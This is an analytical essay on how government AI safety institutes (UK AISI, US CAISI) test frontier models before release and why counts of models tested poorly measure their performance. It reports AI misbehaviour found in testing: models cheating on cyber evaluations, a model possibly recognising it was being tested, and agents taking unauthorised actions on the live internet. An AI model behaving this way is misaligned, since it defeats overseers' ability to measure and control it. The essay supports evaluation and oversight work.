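# Pre-deployment model access as a measure of how well government AI safety institutes perform

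## What the institutes do before a model is released

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Its staff try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developer's protections would prevent it. Two institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models from the leading companies before the public can use them. Permission to do so is called pre-deployment access. Both governments cite the number of models tested as a sign of success, but how well that number measures success depends on what happens during a test.

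### Origins and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It dates its work from November 2023, when the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department employed only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A year later the institute had more than 30 technical staff. It now has more than 100, and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page.

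The American institute also dates from 2023, when an executive order under President Biden established it as the US AI Safety Institute, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. It continued to test models, although observers had expected it to drop safety work and focus on speeding up AI. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

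That budget comparison comes from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", or CAISSI, which began to appear in documents in autumn 2026, is CAISI under a new name. The Associated Press wrote in the same November report that the centre had "until recently" been CAISI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* traces the "recently renamed" body back to the original AI Safety Institute. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment that it issued as CAISI. An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 probably prompted the change. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the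 order mandated the term "super intelligence". Most of the public record of the centre's testing predates the new name and uses CAISI.

Neither institute licenses models or can forbid a company to release one. AISI describes itself as a research organisation that tests systems, informs policymakers and funds research. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. President Trump set up a wider testing framework in June 2026, but his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly withheld authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". OpenAI asked that same day for CAISI testing before release to be made compulsory, The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

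The US government has other ways to stop a model. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on both, citing possible ways around their safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but suspended access, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month and, at the government's request, limited its first users to a small group. The Commerce Department, which is CAISI's parent, used its trade powers to impose the export controls after release, so they gave CAISI no veto beforehand. But they probably affect how free a company feels to refuse a voluntary test by an office of the same department.

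### The voluntary agreements

The earliest arrangement dates from the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where eleven countries and the leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. This agreement was separate from the better-known Bletchley Declaration, a statement of broad principles endorsed by 28 signatories. By the spring of 2024, AISI had tested one frontier model (a model at or near the most capable of its time) before its developer deployed it. In April 2024, the UK and US governments signed a memorandum committing their institutes to compatible testing methods.

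The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The terms cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued under updated memoranda.

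The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second, narrower voluntary scheme alongside these agreements. It applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on classified tests of cyber ability. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases such a model to "other trusted partners", who would normally receive it before the public. The order assigns no task to CAISI by name, though CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the centre has a role in the administration's testing framework. That role is hard to establish from outside, since officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

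All of these arrangements depend on consent, which can lapse. AISI, for example, lost access for a time in 2026. An agreement makes access possible, but the parties still have to settle which model the testers will get and when.

### One test, from terms to release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025. Some of the account described what the institute hoped to do rather than what it always managed, and practice has surely changed since, but the order of events is still a useful guide.

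Before the model arrives, the institute and the developer agree on confidentiality. The institute tells only named staff about the exercise and uses code names for both the developer and the test. AISI also wants assurances that the developer will not log its test questions. A developer that kept them could learn the testing method, and a model later trained on them would score well without being more capable. The testers write down their methods, scoring rules and a draft of the results report in advance, and have them reviewed, because time is short once they have the model.

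The developer then supplies a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the developer may give testers a different checkpoint from the one it releases to the public. AISI was considering whether to do most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, which would leave more time, but it had no settled way to decide when a proxy was similar enough to the released model.

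The version also differs in its safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a tester asks such a model how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model knows the chemistry. So AI Security Institute staff asked for the model intended for release alongside a "helpful-only" one without refusal training. They also wanted to switch the filters on and off, and to have fine-tuning access, which is permission to train the model further on their own data. CAISI has written that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, a description that doesn't specify how often they do so or how much they remove.

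The institute chooses tests according to the harm it is concerned about. AISI tries to identify the steps by which a capability could lead to real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then to test those steps. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one. The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of questions, with a second AI model grading the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden piece of text inside a target computer system. In red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, internet search.

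AISI planned to arrange these methods in tiers and to move up a tier when the lighter tests produced something worrying or surprising.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored work to draw out capabilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
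| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A count of models tested can give the same weight to a model that went through a few days of automated questions and one that specialists spent several weeks testing.

Much of the effort during test runs goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers reword prompts, change settings and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools or try a problem repeatedly. They may also break its safeguards or fine-tune it. A determined attacker would do the same with more time, so weak elicitation understates the danger. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out a model's full capabilities. Testers who tune prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring will overstate what the model can do, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks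 separate.

Testers then interpret the raw score by comparing it with the scores of human experts or novices and of other models. High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or it may be a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous capability. AISI had found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. It also warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and the light tier consists only of automated tests. If those tests miss a capability, nothing triggers the heavier tests that might have found it. AISI listed this as an open problem.

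Finally, the institute reports to the developer, ideally before release. A useful report might describe a specific attack that got past the safeguards, so that engineers can block it and the testers can try again. AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security. The developer then decides what to change and whether to release the model. AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a model is safe.

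### Access, findings and effects

A performance indicator is a figure that an organisation reports so that outsiders can judge how well it does its job. A good one rises when the organisation does better and is unaffected by other changes. The number of models tested before release depends only partly on how well an institute does its job.

Access means that an institute can use a particular version of a model for a set number of days, with certain permissions. It also includes conversations with the developer's engineers, which AISI considers necessary for good testing. The institute uses this access to produce tests and findings. The findings may lead a company to repair a filter or hold back a release, or alert a minister to a threat in time to prepare for it. Both institutes say their purpose is to produce such effects. AISI exists to help governments understand the risks, and CAISI's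 agreements are meant to inform officials and bring about "voluntary product improvements".

AISI's About page lists pre-deployment access among its resources, alongside funding and computing power. That seems right. A bigger budget lets an institute do more, but few people would accept its size as proof that the institute spends it well, and the same seems true of access.

It is still reasonable to track access, because an institute without it cannot test models before release, however good its staff are. Developers also grant access voluntarily, so a company that keeps offering more has presumably found the institute competent and discreet. But a company might offer just as much access to an institute that asks for little and never finds anything embarrassing, so the number of models could rise in either case.

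An institute's findings and their effects would be better evidence of its performance than access is, but outsiders see much less of them. Some secrecy is unavoidable because test reports contain trade secrets and sometimes instructions for doing harm. In the United States the public record has become even thinner. Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The same report compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The way to judge that programme would be to look at the crash results and at how cars changed afterwards. The number of cars delivered to the laboratory would be a poor substitute, but the equivalent figure for AI institutes, the number of models they can test, is often nearly the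 only one available.

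## How many models were tested

The British government says AISI has tested "more than 30" AI models. In the United States, NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations. The institutes count different things and neither has published a list of what it counted, so these figures don't show that CAISI did a third more work than AISI on about an eighth of the budget.

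### Models and evaluations

AISI's count includes some models that were already available to the public when it tested them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2025), said that AISI evaluates models "both pre and post deployment". He did not say how many models were in each group.

CAISI counts evaluations rather than models. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, some look for problematic behaviour, and others examine a company's safety procedures, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Forty evaluations would cover about 13 models if CAISI evaluated each model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities separately, or 40 models if it counted one evaluation per model. NIST did not explain how CAISI counted. It gave the total directly after a sentence about testing models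 before release and assessing them afterwards, so the total probably includes both. The total also includes work on models that "remain unreleased".

Adding the two totals would not work either, because a model tested jointly presumably appears in both countries' figures. The institutes had carried out several joint testing exercises by November 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time).

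### "Over 30" since October 2025

On its first anniversary, in November 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had evaluated 16 models, although it said it also regularly tested publicly available ones. Narayan told Parliament on 28 October 2025 that AISI had tested "over 30 models from leading AI companies" since November 2023. AISI had therefore added at least 15 models in a little under a year, about as many as in its first year.

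After that the wording barely changed. In December 2025 AISI's director put the total at "more than 30 of the world's most advanced models" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The same month AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of test results, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) also gave the number of models behind it as more than 30. On 28 April 2026 the minister repeated "over 30 models" in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). His department used "more than 30" again in July.

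If officials round down to the nearest ten, "over 30" can mean anything from 31 to 39, so AISI might have tested eight more models between October 2025 and July 2026, or only one or two. It must have tested some, because The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its work on Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The official figure did not change as the true number rose, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how much testing AISI did in that period.

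Beaumont put his total under a heading that claimed AISI had tested more frontier systems "than ever before". He may have meant that it tested more in 2025 than in 2024, but he gave only the running total, which reaches a new high whenever the institute tests another model. The description of the models also changed, from models made by "leading AI companies" to the world's "most advanced" ones. The two descriptions may not cover the same 30 models, because leading companies also sell small, cheap ones.

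Both of Narayan's answers responded to questions about compulsory testing. In October a member asked whether the government would assess the effect of mandating tests before deployment. In April he was asked what assessment it had made of requiring independent safety checks. He offered neither assessment. He described AISI's voluntary work and gave the total number of models tested, and in April he added that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. An MP would need to know how many models AISI had missed to judge whether the voluntary system was working, even though a large total makes it sound as if it is.

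### The number in the annual report

AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports to Parliament each year on its performance. In the report for April 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), Emran Mian, the permanent secretary and the department's most senior civil servant, gave the total in an opening statement. He listed it as part of the year's work on AI, along with the Trends Report, access agreements with the major developers and growth in technical staff. But the total covers testing since November 2023, and Mian didn't give a separate figure for the year under review.

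DSIT leaves the total out of the part of the report where it assesses its performance against its official goals. AISI's work falls under a goal called "technology you can trust", which is mostly about online safety, and the achievement the department names there is the publication of the Trends Report. The goal's only key indicator is the percentage of adults who say, in a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom, that they have come across potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the past four weeks. It was 66% in the summer of 2025, down from 68% a year earlier. The survey covers roughly 50 types of harm, and the number of frontier models AISI tests would have no visible effect on the result.

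The department has set aside £240 million for AISI in a research budget that runs to 2029–30, but none of the department's twelve key indicators measures what AISI does. The department says it is updating the indicators to fit its revised goals, so this may change.

The same report uses a better kind of measure for broadband. DSIT gives the share of premises that can get a gigabit connection, defines the speed, names Ofcom as the source and compares the result (86% in July 2025) with a target of 85% by the end of that year. A reader can check the figure, and the department could have missed the target. Buildings are much easier to count than frontier models, but the total for AISI has no definition, target or denominator.

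### What adds one to the count

Suppose a developer sends an institute an early checkpoint in March, a later one in April and the finished model in May. The testers run a cyber test and a biology test on each. The institute could truthfully report one model, three checkpoints or six evaluations.

A count of models leaves out repeat testing, some of which is very useful, such as testing a model again after its developer has repaired the safeguards. A count of evaluations would include these repeat tests, but an institute can also raise that count by dividing a single exercise into several.

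A single project can also cover many models. The business magazine Raconteur reported around the start of 2026 that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them carry out illicit tasks. This looks like the project with the security company Grey Swan that Beaumont listed among the year's achievements, since both accounts give 62,000 as the number of problems found. AISI has not published a definition that would show whether these 22 models count towards its total of "over 30". They could make up most of that total, but if none of them count, AISI has tested many more models than it claims.

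Whether a model is released also affects the count. An institute can test a public model through the same service as any paying customer, so such a test is not evidence of special access. A developer may also show an institute a model that it never releases. That test could be the most valuable of the year, especially if the results helped persuade the company to hold the model back, but it would not appear in any statistic about released models. Many launches now fall between these two cases because a few chosen customers get the model before everyone else.

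Open-weight models need separate treatment because an institute can test them without asking permission. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd (2026) praised those evaluations in a letter to the White House for helping businesses avoid insecure products. CAISI's NIST page now features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

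Tests of open models help governments estimate how soon criminals will be able to download today's best hacking abilities, but they don't show whether developers give the AI Security Institute early access. The institute compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. It found that the open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

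Finally, some new models are minor updates and others are large advances. Version numbers don't reliably show the difference, because companies choose them partly for marketing. An outsider can't tell how much more Mythos 5.1 can do than Mythos 5, even though the name suggests a small revision. A fair count would have to rely on measured capability, which the institute may not know until it has run the tests.

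If a government judged its institute only by the number of models tested, the institute could most easily do well by running light tests on minor updates and public models. There is no public evidence that either institute has chosen its work this way, but readers couldn't tell from the published totals if one had.

### The coverage rate

A more useful figure is the coverage rate, which is the share of the frontier models released in a period that an institute tested before release:

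coverage rate = frontier models released in the period and tested before release ÷ all frontier models released in the period

Each model counts once, however many times it is tested, and tests after release don't count. For example, a hypothetical institute completes 12 evaluations in a year. Four are of open-weight models that are already public. The other eight take place before release but cover only five distinct models, because the institute tests some more than once. Developers release 20 frontier models that year, including those five.

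| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | 4 + 8 | 12 |
| Distinct models tested before release | 8 evaluations of 5 models | 5 |
| Coverage rate | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| Coverage of models that set capability records | 3 ÷ 3 | 100% |

A press release about "12 evaluations" would suggest a busy year, while a coverage rate of 25% suggests that the institute missed most of what mattered. The last row of the table gives a third impression. Suppose that three of the 20 models set new capability records, and that the five models the institute tested included all three. It has then seen every model that could do something no earlier model could, which is probably the best use of a small staff. Another institute might test ten of the 20 and miss all three. Its coverage rate would be 50%, but most people worried about new dangers would prefer the institute with 25%.

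Even so, counting only the record-setting models would be unwise. A less capable model can do a lot of damage if its safeguards are weak, and a model that sets no record overall may still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

The coverage rate can also fall while the total rises. If the hypothetical institute tests eight models before release the following year, its total rises by 60%, but if developers release 40 frontier models that year, its coverage rate falls to 20%. This seems a realistic worry when companies release new versions every few months.

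The main difficulty is deciding which releases count as frontier models and so belong in the denominator. If ten of the 20 releases in the example were minor updates and the institute tested none of those, leaving them out would raise its rate from 25% to 50%. If six of the 20 came from developers that would never offer a foreign government early access, the institute could not have scored above 70%. Leaving out those six would raise its rate to 36% (5 out of 14). That might be a fairer test of the institute's own efforts, but it would hide the models that the government had no chance to examine, which a minister should also care about.

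A government that calculates its own testing rate can raise it by choosing which models count. In the United States, three agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" under President Trump's June order, as Budd noted, and the tests behind it are classified. If CAISI used that threshold, it would have an official denominator that outsiders could not check. An independent list with criteria fixed before the year begins would be imperfect but much harder to adjust afterwards.

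### What outsiders can check

To calculate AISI's real coverage rate, an outsider would need to know which models it had tested before release, and ministers usually refuse to say. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He declined again in February when asked whether AISI had assessed xAI's chatbot Grok before launch, saying only that the institute works with companies to improve safeguards (Narayan (2026), in *Grok*). In March he used the same wording in a second answer titled *Grok* (2026).

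That silence made it hard for Parliament to discuss what had gone wrong with Grok. In May, according to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's "pre-release analysis" had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. But ministers had never confirmed that AISI analysed Grok before release. AISI may not have tested it at all. It may have tested only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, which are among its main concerns, and never looked at images. Or it may have warned xAI, and the company did nothing. Dodds could not know which had happened, and each possibility would lead to a very different verdict on the institute.

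The government has made a few exceptions. In September 2026 AISI's director told a Commons committee by letter that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The director also discussed Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not received. Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to it, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the minister confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name every model under evaluation.

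Both disclosures came amid press reports that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, so ministers had an obvious reason to show that AISI still had access. A coverage rate based on the models officials choose to name would therefore probably be too high, even though the September letter admitted to a gap.

Published test reports don't supply the missing names. Raconteur found that around the start of 2026 AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was about one in fifteen of the models it said it had tested. It has published more since then, including its findings on Mythos, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI still keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

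MPs can question the institute themselves, though that has not always been easy. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away, and Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called for a new one "at the earliest possible opportunity". The committee wanted evidence on AI and the workforce, so the delay was probably not an attempt to avoid questions about access.

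Outsiders know even less about CAISI's 40 evaluations. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department had removed it from its website, and officials did not respond when Reuters asked about it. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the link had stopped working. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while they put the president's order into effect, though it was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Budd responded by asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

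The pause was evidently not complete, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the Journal's story and CAISI's assessment of it is public. But CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models in the evaluations Budd cited without a company's permission. Americans can learn least about the tests that did require permission.

### Secrecy and the case for counting

Some of this secrecy is justified. Naming a model before its launch could reveal to competitors what a company was about to sell. Readers might also take a published name as official approval of the model, although the AI Safety Institute stressed in 2024 that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

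AISI could reasonably refuse to say which models it has tested, even after their release. If it routinely confirmed the ones it had tested, its silence about any other model would suggest that the developer had refused access. Some companies might cooperate less if every refusal became public, although others might cooperate more. Never answering avoids this problem, but only if ministers stick to the policy. Once they have confirmed that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, people will wonder about the models they won't discuss.

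None of this explains why the total has to be so vague. AISI could report each year how many distinct models it had tested before release and how many afterwards, without naming any of them. Observers might guess a few names, since there are few leading developers, but they would learn nothing about the results or methods. The UK government said in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that it published the Trends Report to "strengthen transparency" and build trust. An exact annual figure would serve the same purpose with almost no downside.

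The number of models tested is still worth tracking, because a year in which an institute tested none before release would be important news. Testing many models is also useful in itself, because a score means more when testers can compare it with others. AISI needed to test more than two or three models to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and tests of public models are as useful for that purpose as tests of unreleased ones.

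But a total counted from November 2023 can never go down. When AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its total was still "over 30" models. An annual coverage rate that included limited launches would have fallen.

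## How long the testers had, and how early

An institute's coverage rate is the same whether its staff had a model for three days or two months. The access window, the number of working days on which staff can run tests before release, affects how much they can learn. The lead time, the number of days between first access and release, affects whether anyone can act on the results.

### Documented access windows

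Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes the dates on which it receives models, so outsiders must infer the access windows from remarks in developers' and evaluators' reports. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed such reports in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found access ranging from none before release to more than 20 working days. They noted that some recent evaluations had run longer than earlier ones, but that outside testers still tended to get "days rather than weeks".

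Their clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Citing Anthropic, they report that AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with it. Elsewhere in the paper they say the testers had one week each with this model and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Either way, the testers had about five working days at most.

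Testing windows were already short in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The blog of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists their reports under 19 November and 18 December. A few weeks before the first of those reports, AISI had named "tight timelines, particularly pre-deployment" as a key obstacle to rigorous testing. Charnock and colleagues cite AISI's 2024 work for the point that testers could reach clearer conclusions with more time.

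President Trump's June 2026 order allows the US government up to 30 days with the models it covers. That is about 21 working days, roughly four times what AISI had with Sonnet 4.5. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the limit.

### The European 20-day provision

The best-known standard for how long testers should have access to a model comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the Code agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most serious risks and most testing methods.

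The commitment is to give testers appropriate time, which depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, though people often shorten this to a 20-day minimum. A team rerunning a familiar set of automated questions could reasonably finish in less than 20 days, and one that has to invent a test for a new kind of danger might need much longer.

The provision applies to a developer's own testers, and a separate appendix extends it to independent external ones. The Code defines these as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A signatory can do without them in two situations:

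- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks (within a small margin), and there must be no known difference in design that would materially raise the risk.
- The developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

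None of this gives AISI or CAISI a right to test anything. A developer could meet the commitment by hiring a private evaluator and never contacting a government. The provision is still useful for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses it to assess the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from five other companies. AISI had Sonnet 4.5 for at most a quarter of the time the provision suggests.

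A model that went through all three tiers of AISI's 2024 plan would need around 28 working days of testing, assuming the "several weeks" for the top tier means three. The Code's 20 days would run out partway through the top tier.

Evaluators also need more than time. Under the Code, signatories must provide adequate staff, computing budgets that allow for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. A team with all of these could probably learn more in 10 days than a team without them could in 20.

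### What extra days buy

Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to rerun failed tests, adapt existing methods or build software around the model for a particular task, according to Charnock and colleagues. They fall back on public benchmarks and familiar prompts, which tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. Reruns matter because a test can fail for several reasons. If an agent fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, a tool may have crashed, or the model may have refused an instruction that a slightly different prompt would have got past. To find out, someone has to read the record of the run, fix any fault and try again.

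Testers also need time to check how a model passed a test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill being tested, so testers who have time only to collect scores may overstate the danger as well as understate it. AISI has since released Transect, a tool to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Tools like this should let testers check more in a short time, although a person still has to judge what the agent was doing.

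Other problems require new tests. Apollo found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Repeating the same test would not settle that, because the model could recognise it every time. Apollo would need tests that are harder to recognise, and designing those takes days of skilled work.

Charnock and colleagues assume the number of testers stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. That assumption could easily fail at a small institute. If three companies launch models in the same month, the staff may have 20 days with each model but only a third of their time to spend on it.

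Longer access also burdens developers, who have to provide engineers to support the testers and may have to delay the launch. A company could fairly object to holding back a minor update for a month while outsiders repeat tests that the previous version passed. The objection is weaker when a model is much more capable than the last one, because testers are then least likely to have suitable tests ready.

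### Repeated runs and rare behaviour

Models don't behave the same way every time, so testers also need to repeat their tests. Suppose they want to know how often an agent will attack a system outside its assigned task, and they see no attacks in *n* runs. If the true chance of an attack in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

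(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If each run takes eight hours and the testers can do ten at a time, they complete 30 runs a day.

| Full days of testing | Runs with no attack | Upper bound on the attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 10% |
| 5 | 150 | 2% |
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 20 | 600 | 0.5% |

After five days without an attack, the testers still can't rule out an attack rate of one in 50 runs, which would be alarming for an agent that companies run thousands of times a day. Ruling out a rate half as high takes twice as many runs.

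A small number of test runs can easily miss unsafe behaviour. In July 2026, AISI staff ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of those runs, or about 8%, according to AISI's incident report. If every run had carried that risk, a team with time for only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no such action. With 30 runs, the chance would have fallen to about 8%. The risk probably differed between models, so these figures are rough.

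The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which the model will later be used. It gives no assurance about a prompt that nobody tried. A criminal searching for weaknesses will not choose prompts at random, so the real rate under attack could be far above the bound.

More computers can replace extra days for this kind of work. If the testers could do 20 runs at a time instead of 10, they would finish 300 in five days. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. But doubling the number of computers doesn't halve the time testers need to read the records or invent a better test.

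### Computing limits and measured capability

Testers also have to decide how long to let each attempt run, and they usually cap the steps, time, money or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Until recently a low cap did little harm, because many models soon lost track of a long task or failed to recover from a mistake. AISI explained in earlier work on cyber tests that a larger budget mostly just added cost.

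That no longer holds for the newest models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compared models' results across a range of token budgets. For cyber tasks, it estimated an 80% time horizon, meaning the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The leading models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

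Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also has a cyber range called The Last Ones, a larger simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models run out of budget first on the longest tasks, so tests with a low cap miss the abilities that would worry a government most.

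The same token caps also distort the measured rate of improvement. For models released over the past year, AISI found that cyber time horizons grew about 60% faster when it estimated them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An institute that kept its old limits to make comparisons easier would therefore underestimate both the newest model's capabilities and how fast models were improving.

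More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Cyber security, one of the main things the institutes test, is one of those areas.

Larger token budgets per attempt leave less time for repeated runs. Suppose an institute has enough computing for 3,000 attempts at 2.5 million tokens each during its access window. At 50 million tokens each, it can run only 150. If no attempt shows dangerous behaviour, the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour is 0.1% with 3,000 attempts and 2% with 150. A short window therefore makes it hard to look both for rare behaviour in short tasks and for the most a model can do in long ones.

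AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative" budget by checking whether a model's performance stops improving as the budget grows. The same check would be a good way to judge whether an access window was long enough. If scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time, they had found only a lower limit on what the model could do, however many days they had.

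### Days left before release

An institute can have plenty of time to test and still report too late. The table below compares three hypothetical developers, assuming the testers start on the first day of access and take a week to write up and check their findings.

| Developer | Lead time | Access window | Days left after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 days | 10 working days | 21 |
| B | 21 days | 10 working days | 0 |
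| C | 42 days | 20 working days | 7 |

The testers have access for the same length of time at A and B. If they find a way around A's safeguards, its engineers have three weeks to repair them, and the testers may be able to attack the repaired version. B receives the same findings on launch day. C's testers probably learn more than A's, but C has only a week for repairs. When the launch date is fixed, each extra day of testing leaves one day less for repairs and retesting, unless the testers report urgent findings during testing.

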